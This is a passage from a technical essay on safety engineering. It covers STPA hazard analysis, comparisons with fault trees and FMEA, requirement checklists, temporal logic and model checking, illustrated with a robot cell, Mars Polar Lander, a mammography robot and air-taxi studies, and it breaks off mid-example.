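The table also allows an automatic check for conflicts. If both giving and withholding a command are hazardous in the same context, no rule for that command can be safe there. For example, in an emergency on a moving train, it is hazardous either to open the doors or to keep them closed. Thomas proposes moving passengers to other cars, stopping the train and then opening the doors.

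A nuclear example in Thomas's slides is harder to resolve. A valve can shut off the steam from a steam generator. The relevant conditions are whether each of three pipes has burst and whether the other cooling systems are adequate, which makes 16 contexts. In seven of them, at least one pipe has burst and the other cooling is inadequate. Leaving the valve open may spread contamination or cool the reactor too fast, while closing it cuts off the only cooling that works. A program can flag this conflict, but people have to resolve it. Thomas suggests that it may be best to leave the valve open until the operators find a solution.

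The generated list is complete only for the variables and values that engineers put in. Thomas takes the variables from the hazards, which is a good safeguard. For the robot cell, H-1 yields "robot moving" and "person within reach", not "curtain clear", so the designers' assumption about the curtain stays out of the table. Engineers can still miss a value, though. The train example distinguishes only "aligned with platform" from "not aligned", so it doesn't cover a train that is aligned with a platform on its left but opens the doors on its right.

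In the slides, a variable in the controller's process model can also have the value "unknown". For the cell, this would lead an engineer to decide what the controller should do after a power cut, while the controller still has no evidence that the cell is empty.

### Finding scenarios from the top down

Context tables help with the third step, but the fourth still depends heavily on imagination. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, proposes a more orderly method. Instead of working backwards from an unsafe command to every detailed cause, the analyst writes one broad scenario for each part of the control loop. The next task is to look for a design change that rules out the whole scenario. Only if there is none does the analyst break it down further. For "Resume given while a person is inside", the four scenarios are:

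| Part of the loop | Broad scenario | Possible cause in the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The feedback correctly shows a person inside, but the controller sends Resume | A floor scanner detects the person, but the restart routine reads only the curtain |
| Feedback | A person is inside, but the feedback doesn't show it | The person is standing behind the curtain |
| Command path | The controller doesn't send Resume, but the robot receives it | A maintenance tablet sends Resume directly to the robot |
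| Process | The robot receives no Resume but moves anyway | A worn brake lets the arm sag under a heavy part |

Thomas applies the method to Mars Polar Lander, where the unsafe command was to stop the engines while the spacecraft was still in the air. In his slides, he traces the accident to misleading feedback from the leg sensors. The feedback was misleading when the legs unfolded, but it had been correct again for about a minute by the time the engines stopped. At that point, the accident fits the scenario in which the controller receives correct feedback but acts wrongly.

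An analyst who considered only faulty feedback might have proposed a better sensor or a longer persistence check as the repair. But to explain why the program would stop the engines while every sensor reported "no touchdown", the analyst would have had to look for a stored value, and so could have found the latch.

Thomas reports that in about eight years of trials, the method has always found cases that earlier analyses missed. He also says it has more rules and takes longer to learn, and that it is unclear whether it takes longer to carry out. These are the inventor's own observations, and a second look at any system tends to find something new, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison in which separate teams analyse the same machine.

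### A robot that holds patients for an X-ray

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to MammoBot, a two-armed robot under development in York. Breast X-rays require patients to hold strenuous positions, which is impossible for some people with limited upper-body strength. Staff can't support them during the exposure because of the radiation, so the robot would.

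A light curtain would be useless here because the robot has to touch the patient to do its job. Training patients would also offer little protection, since each would encounter the robot only about once every three years.

The team first drew up the workflow with radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and people with limited mobility. It has eight main stages, from starting the system to releasing the patient. They then used Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD) to consider what would happen if each step was missing, unprompted, early, late or based on a wrong value. Their second analysis used STPA for the actions of the radiographer and the patient.

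STPA produced 35 unsafe control actions. The team rated 19 of them as high hazards, 14 as medium, one as low and one as an annoyance. Four of the high hazards show the range:

| Unsafe action | Person | Possible result | Proposed protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the measured posture before the patient is still | Radiographer | The robot plans its movement from an unstable posture | Require a stable posture first |
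| Triggering the X-ray before checking that the posture is stable | Radiographer | Unnecessary radiation | Lock the exposure until the posture is stable |
| Moving unexpectedly while the arms are positioning | Patient | Collision or misalignment | Pause the arms |
| Not communicating discomfort | Patient | The procedure continues unsafely | Provide a stop signal that takes little effort |

The team also listed seven errors that could occur at any stage, including acting too early or too late for the system's state and trusting the automation too much. Unsafe actions were most common while the robot was measuring the patient's posture and positioning its arms. Radiographers' errors mostly involved timing, attention and reading displays, while patients' errors came from movement, discomfort and misunderstanding.

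Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that many of the hazards come from bad timing, premature actions and misread system states, not from broken components. They applied STPA only to human actions and left technical faults to SHARD, which partly explains this result. The study therefore shows that such hazards exist in this workflow, but not what share of the total they make up.

The analyses led to a stricter set of requirements. The team revised all 19 original requirements and added eight. The team reported that STPA contributed to 14 of these 27 changes, including seven to which SHARD did not contribute.

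One original requirement was that the robot respond to the radiographer's commands in less than a second. If the patient is still moving, a fast response makes the command dangerous. The revised version lets the robot carry out a command only when start-up is complete, the posture is valid and the patient is ready, and the one-second limit applies only after that. Another new requirement, similar to the reset rule in the robot cell, is that the system check the posture, the planned path and the patient's readiness again before it continues after an interruption, a fault or an unexpected movement.

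Some of the new requirements are still too vague to build. The system must wait for a "minimum stabilisation period" after the patient changes posture, but the requirement gives no length. The period has to be long enough for ordinary settling movements to end, yet short enough that the patient isn't left in a strained position. The analysis also records causes in short phrases such as "alert fatigue; time pressure", a format that Leveson and Thomas warn against. The whole analysis is based on a modelled workflow and expert judgement, since MammoBot is a prototype that has not yet treated patients. Stefanakos and colleagues present the requirements as a starting point for testing, not as proof of safety.

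Two of the requirements may also conflict with the robot's purpose. One makes the arms less rigid when the system detects discomfort, and the other moves them to a low-force, low-rigidity position after a fault or an interruption. But the SHARD analysis rates an unintended release as a high hazard, because a patient who is leaning on the arms could lose her balance. Arms with low rigidity may still give some support, and the team recommends safe limits on how loose they may become, but neither requirement depends on whether the patient is relying on them. Thomas's conflict check could flag the problem if that condition were a variable, since both loosening the arms and keeping them rigid can hurt a patient who is in pain and can't hold herself up. The safest response is probably to ease the pressure while still carrying her weight until staff can take over.

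## How much this hazard analysis finds, and what it misses

STPA is an alternative to three older methods. Fault tree analysis starts from one unwanted event, such as a burst tank, and works down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects upwards through the system. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a design and asks what would happen if each step or quantity deviated from what the designers intended.

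The comparisons so far suggest that STPA usually finds things other methods miss, but that those methods also find things STPA's users miss. *An STPA Primer* (2013), a tutorial whose first chapter is by Leveson, makes a stronger claim, calling the causes found with STPA "a superset of those identified by other techniques". If that were true, engineers could drop the older methods.

### TCAS II and the Lake Constance collision

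TCAS II is a system in airliners that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, Leveson (2004) compared her own STPA of TCAS II with a fault tree that the research organisation MITRE had drawn up for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The tree had almost 300 boxes for a single hazard, a near collision in the air. Leveson considered it the best fault tree she had seen for a complex system that relies on software.

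In this comparison, a finding was a possible cause of that hazard. Leveson describes the differences but doesn't count them. One branch of the tree ended with a pilot making the wrong manoeuvre because of the cockpit traffic display. MITRE labelled this a human-factors problem and took it no further. The STPA also covered what information could be missing, wrong or misleading, and why. Another branch ended with TCAS failing to send a message that its designers had dropped years before certification. They had replaced it with the reversal, which changes one aircraft's instruction when the other aircraft doesn't follow its own. The tree didn't cover why a reversal might not be issued.

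In 2002, two aircraft collided over Lake Constance after one crew received conflicting instructions from TCAS and the air traffic controller, and followed the controller. The fault tree had no box for this, while the STPA covered it as a conflict between two controllers. But Leveson already knew about the accident, and she accepts that hindsight may have influenced the result. The same doubt applies to the reversal, which also contributed to the collision. The finding about the traffic display is better evidence because it doesn't depend on knowing about the accident.

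MITRE's team started by listing wrong control actions, much as an STPA analyst would. Leveson adds that much of her analysis could be drawn as a fault tree. STPA's advantage therefore seems to come from the questions analysts ask when they use it, and a team could use the same questions to build a better fault tree.

A test is fairer when the analysts don't already know what went wrong. The Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the power industry, compared STPA with fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP and a fifth method on nuclear-plant controls, using analysts who did not know about a real incident. Leveson and Thomas write in their handbook that in some comparisons of this kind, only STPA found the cause. Hiding the incident removes the hindsight problem, but one incident can't show how often a method succeeds.

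### Nine lists from 21 students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group applied all three methods, each to a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and TCAS. The students had two hours of training in each method and then two hours to write a joint list of software safety requirements. They did not know the researchers' hypotheses.

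| Method | Mean share of requirements | Mean share of requirement types | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 min |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.63 | 94 min |
| Fault tree analysis | 0.231 | 0.40 | 88 min |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", which normally means the share of all existing items that a method finds. They had no independent list of the requirements these systems needed, so they divided each method's count by the total from all three methods.

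The three means add up to 1.000. The sum would be greater than 1 if two methods had shared a requirement and the total had counted it once. So either no two groups wrote the same requirement, which is hard to believe for a train door, or the total included duplicates. The column therefore measures how many requirements the groups wrote, not how many were correct or important. They wrote about 1.9 times as many with STPA as with fault trees, and 1.4 times as many as with FMEA.

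The extra time explains only part of the difference. Per minute, the groups still produced about 10 per cent more with STPA than with FMEA, and 45 per cent more than with fault trees. The differences in the first column were statistically significant, but each mean comes from three lists. The researchers took some of the requirement types from Leveson's book, which may have favoured STPA, and a member of their research group was developing STPA software.

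### Two analysts and an automatic brake

People who had helped develop STPA ran many of the comparisons published before 2017. One of these, on a procedure for changing altitude over the ocean, found 19 safety requirements that were missing from the official analyses. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) is a more independent test, although it is a case study rather than a controlled experiment. One author had already applied STPA to a car's forward collision avoidance system. Another, with long experience in software testing, applied FMEA to the same system without seeing the STPA results.

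A finding was a failure or an unsafe command that could make the system dangerous. The STPA analyst found 22 and the FMEA analyst 21. Thirteen findings matched across the two lists, leaving nine only on the STPA list and eight only on the FMEA list.

Those eight contradict the "superset" claim, at least for this analyst and this system. One was a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which had the highest risk score on the FMEA list. Another was an attacker imitating one of the car's measuring devices. But for the hazards on both lists, the STPA analyst described the causes in more detail and more often included communication errors such as late messages. This matters for timing gaps, where the command may be right but arrive late.

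The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed, by a method biologists use to count animals. The FMEA analyst found 13 of the 22 hazards on the STPA list, or 59 per cent. If he found the same share of all the hazards, his 21 findings imply a total of 21/0.59, or about 36. The two lists together contain 30, which leaves about six undiscovered. The estimate assumes that one analyst's chance of finding a hazard doesn't depend on whether the other found it. Obvious hazards tend to appear on both lists, which would make six too low, but the methods also have different strengths, which could make it too high.

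Neither list contained a hazard that the authors classed as human error. They suggest that the system involves little human input. But by their description, a driver who presses the brake during automatic braking switches the system off for that encounter. A driver who then eases off too soon could lose automatic braking when it is most needed. An analysis that included the driver as a controller should have examined this case.

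### Who does the analysis, and when to stop

A comparison with one analyst per method can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst. Thomas (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, describes a larger trial at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission with 59 staff, from summer hires to people with more than 20 years of experience. He reports that they learned the concepts and found real control-system flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. He also says small teams with varied backgrounds can reach consistent results.

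Thomas helped to develop STPA, and much of his evidence is the participants' opinions. The staff were more cautious about relying on STPA in licensing. They noted that the quality of an analysis depends on the analysts' competence, and that the agency had no specific criteria for judging either. A regulator could learn more by giving the same design to two teams working independently. The overlap between their lists would show how consistent the method is and roughly how much both had missed.

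Critics can also object that an analyst could keep asking for causes forever. The technician is inside the robot cell because a part jammed, the part jammed because a gripper was worn, and so on. Thomas makes the same criticism of fault trees in his earlier work. He notes that analysts often stop when the causes become too complex or are no longer obvious, even though those causes may be the important ones.

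STPA's developers sensibly say, and Sulaman and colleagues repeat, that analysts can stop tracing a cause once they find a design change that deals with it. If a floor scanner blocks Resume whenever anyone is inside the cell, the analysts don't need to list every reason someone might be there. But the scanner may have blind spots, so they then have to examine the design change too.

### Ranking 318 unsafe commands for air taxis

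A complex system can produce more unsafe control actions than a team has time to examine. Researchers at the University of Warwick encountered this problem when they analysed electric air taxi flights between London and Silverstone with the UK Civil Aviation Authority. El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA*, report 318 unsafe control actions, one more than the project's companion paper. They ranked them as follows:

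1. Stakeholders gave each possible loss a severity from 1 to 20, and each unsafe action took the score of its worst loss.
2. The analysts gave each controller an impact factor from 1 for the pilot to 6 for the regulator, according to its place in the control structure.
3. They multiplied the two numbers.
4. Experts separately scored each action for disruption, criticality, difficulty of detection, effect on others and likelihood.
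5. A program varied the experts' scores at random by up to 10 per cent, 1,000 times, to see how much the ranking changed.
6. A matrix combined the product from step 3 with the experts' ranking.

The impact factor has an odd effect, which some of their examples show:

| Unsafe control action | Severity × impact | Expert score (lower is more urgent) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator restricts airspace too late for a flight due to cross it | 20 × 6 = 120 | 59 |
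| Air traffic service gives a wrong route or altitude near other aircraft | 20 × 5 = 100 | 30 |
| Regulator issues a certificate too late for a planned flight | 12 × 6 = 72 | 209 |
| Regulator approves a scheduled flight too late | 4 × 6 = 24 | 209 |
| Pilot requests landing too late while descending to a busy aerodrome in poor visibility | 20 × 1 = 20 | 59 |

The pilot's late request could kill people, but its product is lower than that of a late approval, which mainly causes delay and expense. The experts' ranking partly corrects this. El Badaoui and colleagues accept that the factor may misrepresent the influence of individual commands, and they suggest assessing each command separately. A simpler safeguard would be to examine every action that could cause a death before applying any factor for the controller's rank.

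They describe the random variation as a way to reduce subjectivity, but it only tests whether small changes in the scores would alter the order. Varying a score of 2 by 10 per cent gives values between 1.8 and 2.2, whereas an expert who disagrees might choose 3. Two of their experts ranked one pair of unsafe actions in opposite orders. If all the experts share a mistaken belief, it will affect all 1,000 runs of the simulation.

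The ranking did make the rest of the work manageable. In *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA*, Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified 377 causes for the 110 highest-priority actions and 432 requirements to address them. At that rate, all 317 actions they counted would have led to about 1,245 requirements. After removing duplicates from the 432 and ranking the rest, they had 124 high-priority requirements. Aviation experts compared these with existing regulations, policies and procedures and found 56 gaps, 27 of which also applied to helicopters.

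The 56 gaps are stronger evidence than the 318 unsafe actions, because experts checked them against something outside the analysis. But each gap is a proposed requirement missing from the rules, not a demonstrated danger. One proposal addresses a specific missing signal by alerting air traffic controllers when an aircraft departs from its expected position, altitude or speed. Another is for the regulator to periodically review the performance of the team that issues notices to pilots, and a review like that would be reasonable advice for almost any organisation.

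### Hazards without probabilities

A fault tree can produce a probability. Suppose a hot-water tank bursts only if its relief valve stays shut and its heating stays on. If each failure happens once in 1,000 occasions, independently of the other, the tank bursts once in a million. STPA doesn't produce a probability, which is a disadvantage for a team deciding what to repair first.

Leveson replies that most boxes in a fault tree for software can't have meaningful probabilities. A specification flaw takes effect every time its triggering context occurs, unlike a valve that sticks now and then. Mars Polar Lander's program would stop the engines on every descent in which a leg signal had latched. This is a good argument against giving the software a failure rate, but the triggering context does have a frequency. On the Qantas Airbus, for example, the risk depended on how often a false reading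 was present when a hold ended. Engineers can use STPA to find the dangerous context, then estimate its frequency from flight records or tests. Sandia National Laboratories combined STPA with fault trees for digital controls in nuclear plants because no single method covered all their hazards.

Sulaman and colleagues use the FMEA of the car to show how a risk score can mislead. The score was severity times probability times difficulty of detection, each on a scale from 1 to 5. An attacker imitating a measuring device scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15 out of 125. The probability of 1 would make sense for a random fault, but an attacker chooses when to act.

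### The context nobody lists

The hardest objection to answer is that analysts can't examine a context they haven't thought of. In the air taxi study, one unsafe action is an aerodrome telling an aircraft to hold for too long when its battery is nearly empty. Suppose the analysts had described the contexts only by whether the landing pad was free and whether the airspace was crowded. "Hold" would then seem correct whenever the pad was occupied. The table would look complete, but the analysts would miss the danger unless they added a column for the battery.

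Thomas recommends deriving the columns from the hazards, which helps because a hazard like "the aircraft can't stay in the air" leads analysts to consider the battery. It also helps to include people from different parts of the project. For example, an STPA of Mars Polar Lander could have traced a premature engine shutdown to the leg signal if one of the mechanical engineers had taken part.

The analysis also misses contexts outside the boundary that the analysts choose. The air taxi team did not examine the aircraft's design, so its analysis couldn't have found a flaw like the one in the Airbus's angle-of-attack rules. That was reasonable for a study of how organisations work together, but a manufacturer would need a separate analysis of the design. Testing and monitoring can reveal contexts that no analyst listed.

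### Language models as analysts

A language model can fill in an STPA table in minutes, so the labour of writing hundreds of entries matters less than it did, and the number of entries is a poorer measure of quality. An unsafe control action has a fixed sentence pattern, which a model can follow perfectly while describing equipment the machine doesn't have. "The cell controller provides Resume while the safety gate is open" sounds sensible, but the robot cell in the earlier example has a light curtain and no gate.

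A useful test would count valid, missed and invented entries separately. Suppose experts write their own list of 40 unsafe control actions before they see the model's output. The model produces 60:

| Entries from the model | Number |
|---|---|
| Match the experts' list | 30 |
| Valid, but missing from the experts' list | 5 |
| Repeat another entry in different words | 15 |
| Refer to a command or signal the machine doesn't have | 10 |

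In this hypothetical example, 35 of the model's 60 entries are valid and distinct. Together, the experts and the model found 45 unsafe actions, ten of which the model missed. The five that only the model found would be a real contribution, because the experts had missed them but confirmed them on review. The ten invented entries waste reviewers' time, but the ten missed actions are more dangerous. Reviewers who only check what the model wrote are unlikely to notice them, so the experts should write their own list first.

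The test machine should also be new to the model. Train doors, aircraft brakes and TCAS all appear in published STPA examples, so a model may have seen the answers in training. Good results on those systems would have the same weakness as Leveson's Lake Constance comparison. A much better test would use an unpublished design with a known incident, and withhold the incident from both the model and the experts who write the list.

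## Writing and checking requirements that state time and context

The analysis of the robot cell produced a constraint in plain English: the controller must not send Resume unless someone has pressed the reset button outside the cell and nothing has broken the light curtain since. Two programmers may still turn the word "since" into code differently. To reduce this ambiguity, engineers can, in order of increasing effort, check the requirement against a list of questions about timing, rewrite it in a restricted form of English, or translate it into logic that a computer can analyse.

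### Errors that begin in the requirements

Better requirements prevent accidents only if the errors behind those accidents start in the requirements. The best-known evidence that they do is Lutz's (1993) study of 387 Voyager and Galileo software errors, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, which Leveson cites. Lutz classed 209 of the errors as safety-related, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. For each one, she looked for the fault in the program, the human mistake behind it, and the flaw in the project's working methods that made the mistake likely.

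About half of the safety-related errors (52 per cent on Voyager and 47 per cent on Galileo) were functions that existed but did not meet the requirements. Wrong values in a limit or condition were safety-related more often than errors overall (73 per cent against 54 per cent). Some programs lacked an operation, often a check that an input was reasonable. Most of these faults arose because developers had failed to recognise or understand a requirement, and in nearly half of those cases the requirement was missing. Poor communication between teams caused the great majority of faults at the interfaces between parts, as with the lander's leg test.

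Prokop's newer survey, *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, covers 55 accidents and near misses in use from 1962 to 2023. Prokop judged that extra code could have averted 22 of them (40 per cent). NASA's reviewers classed nine (16 per cent) as situations that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Even if all nine are among the 22, that leaves 13 incidents, including Mars Polar Lander, in which code was missing and someone could have known it. The figures are rough because they rest on judgements made in hindsight.

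### Questions to ask about every input

In *Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems*, Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues (1991) defined criteria for finding gaps in a specification before anyone writes code. Much of the reasoning comes from an earlier report by Jaffe and Leveson (1989), *Completeness, robustness, and safety in real-time software requirements specification*. They treat a requirement as a two-way link between a trigger and an output, so the output must occur when the trigger does and must not occur otherwise.

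The requirement "for each pump signal, add one to the count" implies that if the count did not rise, no signal came. This is false if a signal arrives while the program is switched off. Jaffe and Leveson describe a chemical reactor where this mattered. Staff took the computer offline to change its software while it was counting the revolutions of a pump that fed the reactor. When the computer came back online, it continued from the old count, and the reactor received too much. Every input therefore needs at least the timing condition that it arrives after start-up.

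A requirement about a missing signal also needs to state when the count starts. "If there is no input for 10 seconds, raise an alarm" is incomplete because it leaves this out. A corrected version is "If 10 seconds pass after the last message, raise an alarm."

Another criterion is that the conditions in a specification must together cover every case. If one requirement applies when a reading is above 5, others must apply when it is 5 or less and when no reading comes. Two requirements, one for "a signal arrives" and one for "no signal arrives", would meet this criterion but omit almost every detail. The criterion becomes useful as engineers write down more of their assumptions. If the lander's software specification had mentioned touchdown readings taken below 40 metres, the criterion would have called for another requirement covering readings taken above 40 metres.

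The criteria also cover overload. Suppose a program normally responds in 10 to 20 ms but may take up to 200 ms when it is busy. If the minimum stays at 10 ms, the program can respond to one input after 200 ms and to another, which arrives 50 ms later, after only 10 ms, so the outputs come out in reverse order. To prevent this, Jaffe and Leveson recommend raising the minimum response time along with the maximum.

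Lutz put the criteria into plain English as 16 questions, the *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems* by Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues. Here are five of them, shortened and applied to the lander's touchdown signal:

| Question | Answer in the lander's software specification |
|---|---|
| What is the earliest time at which the software accepts the input? | None given |
| How long does the input stay valid? | No limit |
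| What happens if it arrives when it shouldn't? | Covered only if the sensor still reports touchdown when the shutdown becomes enabled |
| What happens if it never arrives? | One good leg is enough, but no item covers silence from all three |
| Can input from before start-up affect what the software does at start-up? | No answer for the shutdown function, which starts at 40 metres with sensors that have been running for minutes |

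Someone who took "start-up" to mean the start of the whole program would have confidently answered no to the last question, because the start routine did clear the stored values. The questions about earliest time and validity leave less room for that mistake. They were also published five years before the project wrote its touchdown requirements in 1996, so the team could have asked them without hindsight. But a spacecraft with 200 input signals would need 3,200 answers, and it is easier to fill in the table for just the one signal we now know mattered.

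*Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, 2000) reports that engineers also found the criteria, which had grown from 26 to nearly 60, very useful but hard to apply as a checklist. Leveson therefore built most of them into a specification language whose forms have a space for each answer, so that an engineer has to fill it in or record that it doesn't matter.

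Her example is a switch that turns on a device when an aircraft descends through 2,000 feet. An altimeter reading is "obsolete" when the power comes on, and each new reading becomes "obsolete" two seconds after it arrives. The switch calculates the altitude from three altimeters. This altitude starts as "unknown" and returns to "unknown" if all three stop sending for two seconds. The two-second limit would prevent a lander from acting on a reading 63 seconds old.

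The "unknown" value also creates a new case. In Leveson's example, the device turns on only if the altitude was previously "at or above the threshold" and is now "below" it. Suppose all three altimeters stop reporting at 2,050 feet and resume at 1,950. The altitude changes from "at or above" to "unknown" and then to "below", so the condition never becomes true and the device stays off. Someone should decide whether that is acceptable, given what the device does. Leveson found a different flaw in her first version of the switch by applying the criteria.

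### One vague requirement in restricted English

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) accepts requirements written in restricted English with a fixed set of fields. An informal requirement might read, "The robot should stop promptly when someone enters."

| Field | Entry | What the writer had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | In automatic mode | Technicians may move the arm by hand in maintenance mode |
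| Condition | when curtain_broken | The controller can read the curtain but cannot sense a person |
| Component | the cell_controller | The arm's own stopping time needs a separate requirement |
| Timing | shall within 30 milliseconds | How much of the total delay the controller may use |
| Response | satisfy stop_sent | The controller's duty ends when it sends the command |

The result reads: "In automatic mode, when curtain_broken the cell_controller shall within 30 milliseconds satisfy stop_sent." The fields don't guarantee a good requirement. If the writer leaves the timing blank, it defaults to "eventually", and a controller that stopped the robot a week later would comply. The choice between "when" and "whenever" also changes the meaning. "When" applies at the moment the curtain changes from clear to broken, or as automatic mode begins if the curtain is already broken, while "whenever"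 applies at every moment that the curtain is broken.

Each sentence has a precise meaning, so software can translate it into logic and compare it with the others. Engineers can also use the *SpeAR* framework to write formal requirements and analyse them early in development.

A set of requirements is consistent if at least one possible course of events satisfies all of them. It is realizable if the controller can satisfy them whatever its surroundings do, without knowing the future. The two rules in Waymo's school-bus recall show the difference when written in this form:

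- Whenever arm_out, the car shall immediately satisfy not moving.
- Whenever blocking_bus, the car shall immediately satisfy moving.

The two requirements are consistent, because on many days no car is ever in both situations, but they are not realizable, because no output is right when both conditions are true. A realizability checker would report the conflict and the combination of inputs that causes it. Waymo's software is surely more complex than these two sentences, but a requirements document could contain both.

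One way to make the checker accept the pair is to add the environment assumption that a car waiting for a school bus is never blocking it. That assumption may have been nearly true in Waymo's software until the August 2025 release. An assumption added to resolve a conflict therefore needs its own test.

Requirements can also be unrealizable because they call for foresight. The requirement "Send Stop 100 ms before anyone breaks the curtain" is consistent, but no controller can meet it.

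Neither check would have found the original flaw in the robot cell. The requirements "stop whenever the curtain is broken" and "resume whenever it is clear and parts are waiting" are consistent and realizable, but a controller that follows them can still start the arm while a technician is inside the cell.

### Temporal logic and the word "since"

Temporal logic is a notation for statements whose truth changes over time. It describes a run of the machine, called a trace, as a list of steps. At each step every signal has a value. Ordinary logic supplies "and", "or", "not" and the arrow →, which means "if … then". Temporal logic adds operators that refer to other steps:

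| Operator | Usual letter | True at the current step if |
|---|---|---|
| always p | G | p is true now and at every later step |
| eventually p | F | p is true now or at some later step |
| next p | X | p is true at the next step |
| p until q | U | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that |
| previously p | Y | p was true at the step before this one |
| once p | O | p is true now or was true at some earlier step |
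| p since q | S | q is true now or was true earlier, and p has been true at every step after that |

The light-curtain constraint then becomes:

always (resume → (not broken since reset))

Here "reset" means a new press of the button. The formula looks like an exact copy of the English sentence, but it has a hole. By the definition of "since", the curtain has to stay clear only *after* the step in which someone presses the button. Suppose a colleague presses it just as the technician walks in:

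| Step | What happens | reset | broken | not broken since reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The colleague presses the button while the technician crosses the curtain | True | True | True |
| 2 | The technician is inside | False | False | True |

The formula allows Resume at both steps. The repair is to count a press only if the curtain is clear at that moment:

always (resume → (not broken since (reset and not broken)))

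The English sentence left this case open, and most readers would not have noticed. The corrected condition is also easy to program with one stored value, which can be called "armed". At each step:

armed = not broken and (reset or previously armed)

This is a latch, like the one in the lander's software, but the formula specifies what clears it as well as what sets it. A new trace begins after a power cut, so "armed" must start as false.

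A controller that never sends Resume satisfies the formula too. A specification usually needs both safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which state that something good does happen. One way to require production in the cell is "always (armed → eventually resume)", but the controller can be sure of satisfying this only by sending Resume at every step while the cell is armed, even when no parts are waiting. If it waits for parts, someone may walk in first. The controller then can't send the required Resume until somebody presses the button again, which may never happen. A better version requires Resume in the same step whenever the cell is armed, the robot is stopped and parts are waiting.

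### Two versions of the lander's rule

"Once the shutdown is enabled, stop the engines after two touchdown readings in a row." That sentence has at least two translations. For one healthy leg, they are:

- Version A: stop if enabled and once (touchdown and previously touchdown)
- Version B: stop if (touchdown and enabled) and previously (touchdown and enabled)

In version A, the two readings can come at any time, and only the stopping has to wait until the shutdown is enabled. In version B, both readings must come while it is enabled. A short trace separates them:

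| Step | Lander | touchdown | enabled | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leg unfolds | True | False | Continue | Continue |
| 2 | Leg still moving | True | False | Continue | Continue |
| 3 | Leg at rest | False | False | Continue | Continue |
| 4 | At 40 metres | False | True | Stop | Continue |
| 5 | Foot touches the ground | True | True | Already stopped | Continue |
| 6 | Foot on the ground | True | True | Already stopped | Stop |

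The lander flew with version A. Its software specification left out a sentence, but even that sentence could have been read either way. Writing the requirement in logic forces the author to choose one reading, because the word "enabled" has to go either inside the brackets or outside.

The one-line repair for the 2001 lander is slightly looser than version B. It requires a touchdown reading in each of the latest two passes, but the earlier reading may come just before the shutdown is enabled. For a false signal at exactly that moment, the two versions differ by one reading, or 10 ms.

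### How a model checker finds the trace

A model checker is a program that examines every state a model can reach. For the lander, the work would go like this:

1. Engineers describe the program. Each of the three legs has a current reading, a last reading, a stored state and a health value, all with two possible values. The whole lander also has an enabled flag and, say, five phases of descent. That gives at most 2¹² × 2 × 5 = 40,960 combinations.
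2. They describe the surroundings. A sensor reports touchdown on the ground, may report either value while its leg unfolds, and reports no touchdown the rest of the time.
3. They state the property to check: if the engines stop, a foot is on the ground.
4. The checker starts from the initial state and works out every state the lander can reach in one pass of the program, then in two, and so on. It checks the property in each new state.
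5. If the property fails, the checker traces its path back to the start and prints it. Engineers call this a counterexample.

Here the counterexample would be only a few passes long. The real program took thousands of readings before the shutdown, but the checker doesn't need to repeat them because it examines each combination of values only once, and after the leg comes to rest, each pass returns to the same combination.

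Model checking has an advantage over testing because it can cover cases that testers overlook. The lander's testers tried a stuck sensor but did not think of a signal that came and went. A model checker tries both, provided the description of the surroundings allows both. According to *Formal Specification and Quantitative Analysis of a Constellation of Navigation Satellites* (2014), researchers have modelled the lander's entry, descent and landing with a checker called Murphi.

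### What the proof leaves out

If the engineers had written in step 2 that a sensor reports touchdown only on the ground, the checker would have searched every state and found nothing wrong. Its proof would have been valid under that assumption, but the real lander's legs could trigger a sensor before landing.

The choice of property matters just as much. If the engineers had checked the program against the four items in the lander's software specification instead of "if the engines stop, a foot is on the ground", version A would have passed, because none of those items limited the age of a reading. In the notation W, S ⊢ R, a model checker can establish that the requirement R follows from the assumptions W and the specification S, but not that W is true or that R is what people need.

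Two papers that mention the lander reach different conclusions about whether verification could have found the problem, and both are right because they are about different models. *Analogue-digital systems and the modular decomposition of physical behaviour* (2018) holds that no amount of verification from a software specification would have found it, and that only detailed theoretical analysis or field testing could have. *Compositional Formal Analysis Based on Conventional Engineering Models* (2020) holds that a formal model of the legs could have exposed the clash with the software automatically. The false signal was missing from the specification, and a model of the legs would have contained it only if somebody who knew about the 1997 leg test had put it there.

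### Adding clocks

The formulas so far count steps, which works when a program runs at a fixed rate. For delays that vary, engineers can use timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with one or more clocks. All clocks run at the same speed, and a transition can reset a clock to zero. A transition may have a condition such as "only if the clock shows at least 5 ms", and a state may have a limit such as "leave before the clock passes 200 ms".

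The network between the cell controller and the robot makes a small example. When the controller sends Resume, the network changes from "empty" to "carrying Resume" and sets a clock to zero. It can deliver the message at any time from 5 to 200 ms later. A second automaton with its own clock does the same for Stop. The checker would find this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The cell is armed, and the controller sends Resume |
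| 1 ms | A technician breaks the curtain |
| 20 ms | The controller sends Stop |
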